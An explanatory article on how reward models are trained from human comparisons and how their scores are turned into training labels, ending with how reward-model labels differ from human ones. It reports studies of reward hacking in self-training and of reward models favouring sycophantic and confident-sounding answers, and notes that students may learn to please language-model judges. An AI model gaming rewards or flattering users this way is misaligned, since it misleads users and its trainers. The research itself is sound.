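# Training labels made from reward-model scores, and the biases they pass on

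## How human comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. A developer collects many such choices and trains the reward model to predict them. The trained model can then score any answer.

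Developers can use the reward model to label training data. They have a model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and train a model on the best-scoring ones as though a person had picked them. The model that learns from these labels is called the student, and a label from an imperfect automatic source like this is called a weak label. The reward model's mistakes can end up in the training data, and from there in the student. Which mistakes get through depends a good deal on what the reward model was trained on.

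### What annotators record

A reward model is trained on preference data. Each record contains a prompt (the text a user gives the model), two or more answers, and which answer somebody judged better. The researcher Nathan Lambert gives a small example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, so the record contains the prompt, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one.

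"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the alternative shown. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a comparison can be useful even when every answer in it is wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 40,476 human comparisons. Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their rating in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most, but dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Pairs with a final score of zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used to train the reward model. There were more than 6,400 annotators, and those who worked on the science, programming and foreign-language portions needed a degree, work experience or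 fluency.

People use a 1-to-5 scale differently, which is a problem for grading answers even though a grade seems to carry more information than a choice between two. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people graded how well captions fitted pictures, and one caption got a 1 from three of them and a 5 from two others. When the researchers converted each person's grades into better-or-worse verdicts, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. When the same people compared captions directly, they agreed 90% to 95% of the time. The study was tiny, with ten questions per task, and some of the comparisons were easy. Comparing was also only slightly faster, at about 9.5 seconds a question against 10.2 for grading.

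The case for comparisons in modern machine learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier to give than scores and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

Comparisons differ from individual grades in more than noise, though. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the grades annotators gave to answers shown one at a time with those for answers shown in pairs. The two were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, which the study attributes to annotators focusing on different qualities when they can see a rival answer.

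People also disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that much later work followed, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, partly because they had thrown out the votes that disagreed.

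### From choices to scores

Since the same person may choose differently on Thursday, the sensible thing to predict is a probability. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so the convention is to write each strength as $e^{r}$ and work with the score $r$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

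$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

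Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developer takes a language model that already handles text well, removes the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, and puts in one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. For each record the network scores both answers, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

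| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.27 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher and under 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher, so correctly ranked pairs soon have little effect on training as the gap widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

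InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of two. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data) in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

The Bradley–Terry model is convenient, but some of its assumptions are doubtful. It gives each answer a single score, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, whatever people actually choose. It also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between scores grows, but real annotators sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps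 any prediction at 95%. The loss depends on which answers people chose but not on why, so using any feature that tends to go with winning will lower it, whether or not annotators cared about that feature.

### Why a score means nothing by itself

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. A score of 4 on its own therefore doesn't show that a response is good, the way a rating of 4 out of 5 stars would.

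Developers often shift the scores to a convenient zero point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. They used one shift for the whole model, but because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, the loss stays the same even if each prompt's scores are shifted by a different amount.

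Suppose two answers to a question about tax score 5 and 4, and two answers to a request for a poem score 1 and −1. Subtracting 10 from both tax scores would not change how well the reward model fits its training data. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four would keep both tax answers before the subtraction and both poems after it.

In practice, the scores are less arbitrary across prompts than this suggests. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to hundreds of prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and checked how helpful human raters had found them. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, which they estimated from separate answers. This made the selection worse for all six of the main reward models they tried, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, whereas it should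 have helped if the differences between prompts were noise. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise comparisons, so their scores seem to reflect, to some extent, which prompts get good answers, even though the loss does not require this.

It is not reliable. In the same work, a small model that learned only from comparisons picked answers rated 0.18 points lower than those picked by a comparable model that had also learned each prompt's average rating. Another possible remedy is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is compatible with the theory.

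### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to train a student on selected answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means showing the model a prompt and an answer and raising the probability that it would write that answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. The loss adds up how surprising each token of the given answer was:

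$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Training raises all three probabilities. Developers use the same loss when they first train a language model on a large amount of text, but here they usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them.

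This loss doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues objected that it treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error, and that it trains the model to imitate every example, including poor ones. Quality therefore has to be judged earlier, when the answers in the training set are chosen. The student model trains on those answers in the same way whether a person or a reward model chose them.

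### A live signal or a set of labels

The better-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. For InstructGPT, the model in training wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This cycle repeated throughout training, with the reward model scoring each new answer. A model trained this way can drift toward any kind of answer that the reward model overrates. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward as the model moved away from its starting point, partly to stop it from producing answers too unlike those the reward model had seen in training.

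Making training labels uses the same scores only once. The developer generates a batch of answers, scores them, keeps some, and saves the result as an ordinary dataset. The student then learns from this dataset through supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. Lambert calls the fine-tuning version one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this area.

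The student has no access to the reward model during training and cannot probe it for weaknesses. But a wrong label is reused on every pass through the data, and it affects every other model trained on the same file. Developers can inspect the labels before training starts, which is harder to do with reward scores computed during a run.

Developers want labels from reward models mostly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a judge (a language model prompted to compare answers) costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000, and the data arrives over about six weeks. Suppose a developer wants the best of ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts. If people choose it by knockout, they make nine comparisons per prompt, or 90,000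 in all, which costs at least $90,000 if each pair is compared once. A reward model can find the best answer by scoring each one once.

Besides costing money, human comparisons cover only answers that someone has already read. As a model trains, it starts to write answers that are not in the comparison data, and Lambert notes that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. A reward model can score the new answers immediately. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts and then supplied the reward for training on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Those scores were extrapolated from people's comparisons of other answers, and checking any one of them would have required asking a person.

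## Turning scores into labels, step by step

A developer chooses prompts, has a model write several answers to each, scores the answers with the reward model, and converts the scores into labels that a student model can train on. Some developers then repeat the cycle with the improved student. The conversion deserves the most attention because the same scores can produce quite different labels.

Suppose a prompt asks why the Moon has phases and how often they repeat, and a model writes four answers. Answer A is long and bulleted and has one factual mistake. It gives the period as 27.3 days, which is how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, instead of 29.5. The reward model still scores it highest, at 1.8. Answer B is short and correct and scores 1.1. Answers C and D score 0.9 and −0.4.

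### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

The simplest source of prompts is the set the developer already used for supervised fine-tuning, although Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. Developers can also pick prompts for a particular skill. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small chatbot from the Chinese video site Bilibili. Its developers took writing prompts from their fine-tuning data because open-ended writing rarely has one best answer to imitate.

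The developer then decides how many answers to sample. Lambert writes that successful uses have sampled 10 to 30 or more per prompt and that sampling too few makes training biased or noisy. Recent projects often sample fewer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) both describe sampling four. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes sampling 50, but these were suggested search queries, which are short and take little compute to generate. More candidates make it more likely that one of them is good, but also that the reward model overrates a bad one.

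Sampling has to be random enough for the answers to differ. This is usually controlled by the temperature $T$, which changes each next-token probability $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 makes them 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature near zero, the model would write almost the same answer every time and the reward model would have nothing to compare. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range.

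The answers usually come from the student, so that training adjusts the kind of text it writes. When Li and colleagues built pairs to teach their model to refuse unsafe requests, they first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The model gave this text very low probability, and training on it made the model refuse too often and forget other things. They avoided this by prompting the model to write its own refusals.

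Others mix in answers from several models, though Lambert notes that nobody has established best practices for this. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The theory is that the contrast within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers. This method also doesn't need a scorer to pick the winner.

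### Scoring answers that already exist

A developer who already has pairs of answers, for instance from a public dataset of human comparisons, can score those instead of sampling new ones. The developer can then replace the human label with one based on the scores, or keep it and add the gap between the two scores, since the label alone doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. REBEL, one of many DPO variants that Lambert lists, adds the score gap in this way.

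Scores can vary a lot between datasets. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training chatbots, used the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score the chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. In Arena Human Preference, which has by far the longest answers, both chosen and rejected answers got high scores. HelpSteer3 had the largest average gap between chosen and rejected scores. A rule such as "drop every pair whose scores differ by less than 1" would therefore probably remove a much larger share of some datasets than others.

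A developer who relabels old pairs can check the reward model against the original human judgments. Newly sampled answers have no such judgments, but they reflect what the student writes now, including any faults it has developed since people compared the old answers. Discriminator-guided DPO, which Lambert also lists, keeps the labels up to date by having the reward model label new answers during training.

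### Imitating the best answer

The most direct method is to keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and use it as a target for supervised fine-tuning. In the Moon example, the student trains on answer A. Training uses the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of every token in A, including "27.3". This loss doesn't depend on the reward-model score, so training would be the same if A had scored 1.11, just ahead of B.

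This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The name comes from a statistical technique for sampling from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and throwing out the draws that fail a test. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out a repeated version in three steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, then go back to step 1 with the new model.

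The cycle continues until the average reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with a reward model whose scores matched the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. Because the steps are separate, a developer needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically needs four.

Repeatedly training a model on its own highest-scoring answers can narrow the range of what it writes. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) kept the best answers from a batch of, for example, 16, took one training step and sampled again, but added a penalty to the loss for moving away from the original model. When they varied the training settings, the reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs, compared with 15% of PPO runs. A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers, and they found that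 the penalty lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking.

Developers can also keep more than one answer per prompt. In *From Clicks to Preference*, the pipeline ranks the 50 suggestions, removes duplicates and trains on the top three. If it didn't remove duplicates, the top three could easily be the same suggestion in slightly different words.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers may change it even if the selection is useless. The code that accompanies Lambert's textbook therefore pairs each run on reward-selected answers with one on randomly selected answers. If the reward-selected run doesn't do better, either the reward model or the candidate answers gave no useful signal.

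### Keeping everything above a threshold

A threshold keeps every answer that scores above it, however many there are. The best-known example is ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023 and tested on machine translation. ReST generates a large batch of answers, fine-tunes the model on those above a threshold, then raises the threshold for further rounds of training on the same batch.

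With a threshold of 1.0, the Moon prompt yields two targets, A and B. The student now trains on both the correct figure of 29.5 days and the wrong one, and the loss weights the two answers equally despite their different scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would add C, and raising it to 2 would remove the prompt from the training set.

This can skew the data toward prompts that score well. Lambert illustrates a similar rule, which keeps the top answers overall, using five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the five highest-scoring answers in the whole set gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. One remedy is to cap the number of examples per prompt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping at most three attempts per task, and only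 those that earned the full reward and passed further checks.

A threshold also discards the difference between an answer that barely passes and an excellent one, and some evidence suggests that this hurts the trained model. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on its own generated images, which an automatic scorer had rated. One kept the 204,181 of 357,300 samples that scored at least 0.5 and weighted them equally, while the other weighted the samples by reward. The reward-weighted version scored higher on every benchmark, and on several the thresholded version did no better than the model it started from. This result may not carry over to text, because the study used images and a different kind of scorer.

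### Pairing the best with the worst

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a chosen and a rejected answer. The usual method is to choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one, so here A is chosen and D is rejected.

DPO starts from a result in reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximises the score $r$ minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the student as it was before training. The ideal student then gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

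$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score shows that $r$ equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a margin that a developer can compute from the two models' probabilities:

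$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right], \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $m$ in place of the score gap. The student starts identical to the reference model, so $m$ is initially 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value that Li and colleagues also used, raising A's log-probability by 5 and lowering D's by 5 increases $m$ to 1 and reduces the loss to 0.31.

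Lowering A by 5 and D by 15 gives the same $m$ and the same loss. Lambert notes that DPO often makes both answers less likely, the rejected one more so, and that the freed-up probability may go to text in neither answer. The practical effect of this isn't well understood.

Taking the best and the worst leaves out B and C. It also discards the margin between the scores: A against D gets the same label whether they differ by 2.2 or by 0.02. Developers often use the margin first to decide which pairs to keep. *CantoneseLLM v2*, for example, describes dropping pairs whose combined scores differ by less than 1.0.

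Developers can add other conditions, but they disagree about which ones. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the chosen answer also had to be longer than the rejected one, and two of the four candidates came from a prompt asking for an extremely detailed response, because the developers assumed this would produce better answers. A month later, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* described excluding any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the student from learning a length bias. If answer D were short, the first rule would keep the Moon pair and the second might remove it.

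### Soft labels

A chosen–rejected pair treats the reward model's verdict as certain. A soft label keeps the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. A scores 0.7 more than B, so the label for A against B is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$. For A against D it is $\sigma(2.2) = 0.90$. Writing $q$ for this number, the DPO loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

An ordinary DPO label is the special case $q = 1$, in which a larger $m$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing $m$ up. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$, that is, when $m$ equals the gap between the two scores. For A against B that gap is 0.7, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of A over B would be about 1,100 times what they were under the reference model. Small changes in each token's probability are enough to produce this, because an answer's probability is a product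 over hundreds of tokens.

Soft labels also change the strength of each pair's pull on $m$, which is $q - 0.5$ at the start of training. An ordinary label gives a pull of 0.5 for every pair, while the soft labels give 0.40 for A against D and only 0.17 for A against B. The student still learns to prefer the answer with the mistake over the correct one, but less strongly.

The probability is only as accurate as the scores. A label of 0.67 means that people are predicted to pick A about two times out of three. It does not mean that A has a 33% chance of containing an error. If the gaps between the reward model's scores are too large, the soft labels will be overconfident.

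Conservative DPO, which Lambert describes as a guard against overfitting, is a cruder approach that ignores the scores and assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. If the developer assumes that 10% are wrong, every pair gets a label of 0.90, which fits A against D but is too high for A against B. Soft labels can also come from a weaker model instead of a reward model.

### Writing the score into the prompt

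The remaining method keeps all four answers and trains the student to write each one when the prompt includes that answer's score. It again uses the supervised fine-tuning loss.

After training, the developer puts a high score in the prompt, and the model should give the kind of answer that was paired with high scores in training. SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, uses separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, so a user can ask for a particular mix. Mukobi and colleagues describe an earlier method called Quark, which sorts answers into bands by reward and gives each band its own special token.

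Bad answers are useful here because they teach the student what a low-scoring answer looks like, so it can be steered away from writing one. But if long, bulleted answers tend to score well, asking for a high score is partly asking for length and bullets. For the Moon prompt, that request would produce something like A.

### What the conversions keep

| Conversion | Label for the four answers | Information it discards |
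|---|---|---|
| Best answer | Imitate A | B, C and D, and all the margins |
| Threshold of 1.0 | Imitate A and B equally | C and D, and the gap between A and B |
| Best and worst | Prefer A to D | B and C, and the size of the gap |
| Soft labels | A over B 0.67, A over C 0.71, A over D 0.90, B over C 0.55, B over D 0.82, C over D 0.79 | The overall level of the scores |
| Score in the prompt | Imitate all four, each with its score | Differences within a band, if the method uses bands |

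None of these labels puts B above A, so the conversion affects only how strongly the student learns the reward model's mistake.

Shifting or rescaling the scores also affects some conversions but not others. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change the best answer, the best–worst pair or the soft labels, because these depend only on the order of the scores or the differences between them. But all four answers would then pass a threshold of 1.0, and any scores written into prompts would change. This matters because the reward model's training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Doubling the scores also preserves their order, but it changes the soft labels to 0.80 for A against B and 0.99 for A against D. Dong and colleagues rank answers within each prompt partly because ranking is insensitive to scale, and they suspect that this insensitivity also makes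 their method more robust to noisy rewards.

Ranking answers within a prompt always puts one on top, even if all the candidates are bad. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores carry some real information about which prompts get good answers, which suggests that this information is worth using. A developer can combine a score threshold with ranking. *RubricHub* (2026), for example, first removes answers below a threshold and then keeps the best of the rest.

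### The same student with two different scorers

If the labels matter, a better scorer should produce a better student from the same prompts and training method. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2*. They took 20,000 prompts not used to train either scorer and sampled eight answers to each at a temperature of 1.0. The scorer then compared answers in a tournament to produce one chosen–rejected pair per prompt, and they trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

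Both scorers learned from the same 5,000 comparisons, and both pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The baseline scorer reasons in writing before picking. The other scorer, C2, first has a second model write a rubric (a checklist of yes-or-no questions for that prompt). C2 then decides whether the rubric is helpful or misleading, and ignores it if it seems misleading.

Kawabata and Sugawara ran the experiment with two starting models. The accuracy column shows how often the scorer picked the right answer, averaged over four benchmarks. Random guessing would score below 50%, because one benchmark offers four options and another counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the answers switch order. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the student's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

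| Starting model | Source of the labels | Scorer's accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | No DPO training | – | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | Baseline scorer | 55.0% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | C2 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | No DPO training | – | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Baseline scorer | 74.7% | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | C2 | 78.5% | 40.9% | 74.6% |

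The more accurate scorer produced the better student each time. For Tulu3, a gain of 3.3 points in the scorer's accuracy came with a gain of 6 points on AlpacaEval, about as much as the baseline labels had added. For Qwen3, a slightly larger gain in accuracy came with a gain of only 2.7 points. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's earlier training had made its answers less varied, so the scorer's choice among the eight mattered less. Qwen3's baseline scorer was also no more accurate than Qwen3 with no scorer training (75.0%), which may be why the baseline labels helped so little.

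The win rates are based on judgments by language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rather than people, so the students could have learned partly to produce answers that such judges rate highly. The experiment also covers only DPO pairs, so it doesn't show how much a better scorer would help a student that imitates the single best answer.

### Who still selects with reward models

In June 2025, selecting answers with a reward model was still common. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists this as a standard use of reward models, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that mainstream methods for tasks without checkable answers largely relied on Bradley–Terry reward models.

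The more recent examples are mostly small or specialised. *Helios* (2025), on a language model for the energy industry, describes ranking candidates with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top few. For Bilibili's chatbot, Li and colleagues used reward models to help cut more than ten million instruction–answer pairs to under 100,000, and also to build DPO pairs for writing. Their July 2026 report compares the chatbot's base model only with models from 2023 and 2024, so it may describe older practice.

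Where a program can check the answer, developers have little reason to use a reward model. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, describes sampling four solutions to each maths question and keeping those whose final answer matched the known one. A check like this would reject the Moon answer that gives 27.3 days, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear, and it accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. The pipeline in *Skill Weaving* (2026) matches final answers in maths, runs the code for programming tasks, and uses two reward models only for open-ended instructions.

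Language-model judges now do much of the scoring, even for open-ended answers. Lambert writes that most popular DPO datasets now come from a leading language model rating other models' answers. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b rated each answer from 1 to 10. For CantoneseLLM v2, the judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the developers collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. In *RubricHub*, an answer's score depends on which items of a weighted checklist it satisfies. These projects changed the scorer but kept the rest of the procedure, so converting their scores into labels loses the same information.

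Some larger developers have also moved away from single-number reward models in reinforcement learning, where scores are used immediately rather than saved as labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports dropping them altogether. Rules and test cases handle tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest, the model being trained judges its own outputs using rubrics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar mixture, in which a generative reward model compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference answer. But the *Rufus-Air* recipe still uses Skywork's single-number reward model, with a penalty for length.

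These projects' developers all publish their methods. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

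## How reward-model labels differ from human labels

A student model can learn different things from two equally accurate sets of labels. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in exactly half of them. A group of annotators labels 80% of the pairs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to length. A reward model also labels 80% correctly, but all its mistakes are on pairs where the longer answer is worse. The annotators pick the longer answer in 50% of the pairs and the reward model picks it in 70%, so a student trained on the reward model's labels will learn to write longer answers.

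### Random and systematic error

The annotators in this example make random errors, which are unrelated to any feature a student could learn. The reward model makes a systematic error, which is correlated with a feature of the answer, in this case its length.

Random errors partly cancel out when several people judge the same pair. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine people, this rises to 90%. In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Noise in the researchers' own verdicts probably limited the gain, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one part of the data.

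Collecting one label for each of many pairs has a similar effect. Suppose 80% of people would choose answer A over answer B, but a quarter of the labels flip at random. The share of labels favouring A falls to 65%, and the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. A still scores higher, so the noise mainly increases the amount of data the reward model needs.

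A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeating the scoring doesn't correct errors. If the model scores long answers too highly, it does so on every prompt, and collecting more labels only makes the pattern easier for the student model to learn.

Human errors are also partly systematic. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, includes 240 human comparisons between three video generators. Raters agreed only 59.4% of the time on average. But each pass through the comparisons gave a nearly consistent ranking of the three generators, and the rankings differed from pass to pass. The raters seem to have had stable but conflicting tastes. Pooling labels from many people cancels out conflicting tastes, but not a taste that most of them share.

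### How often people agree with each other

Two human judges comparing written answers typically agree around 70% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

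How often people agree on a label also depends on how different the two answers are. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were samples from the same reinforcement-learning model, and about 80% when one was written by a model and the other by a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Developers who sample several answers from one student therefore produce pairs that people find harder to judge.

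A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so it will pick a winner even where people see a tie, unless the developer sets a minimum score gap. When people disagree with each other, it is often about whether either answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred one answer, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.68 corresponds to about 84% agreement if both options are equally common.

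### How often reward models agree with people

*DualEval* (2026) compares a public and a proprietary reward model on pairs where people had chosen a clear winner:

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |

The public model does little better than guessing on coding. These figures also exclude ties, the pairs people find hardest to separate.

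In the study of research reports, a rubric-writing model trained on the experts' choices reached 65.7% accuracy. The study treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit for such a model. A model could exceed that limit, however, because one that learns the majority view can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward-model scores correlated less well with human ratings when annotators disagreed or thought two answers were similar in quality. It suggests that this is because reward models learn mostly from examples on which people agree.

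Reward models are also weak at judging unfamiliar answers. *IsoVRBench* altered video clips in various ways and tested nine reward models on them. For two alterations that reused frames, the median reward model was right 39.8% and 47.7% of the time, while people were right 93% and 100% of the time. Each alteration had only 45 pairs, but these gaps are too large to be chance. People can notice a fault they have never seen in a comparison, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate from its training data.

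### Checking facts

An annotator can look up a date, redo a calculation or run code, but an ordinary reward model cannot, so it can catch a factual error only if it learned enough in training to recognise the error.

In practice, annotators may do little to check accuracy. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers $0.25 per pair and expected each comparison to take less than a minute. The instructions asked workers to consider accuracy, but a minute is barely enough time to read two long answers.

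Reward models are also influenced by how confident an answer sounds. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a plainly stated wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although the hedged one is less misleading.

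*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar test with prompts in which the user makes a false claim. The researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the claim and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

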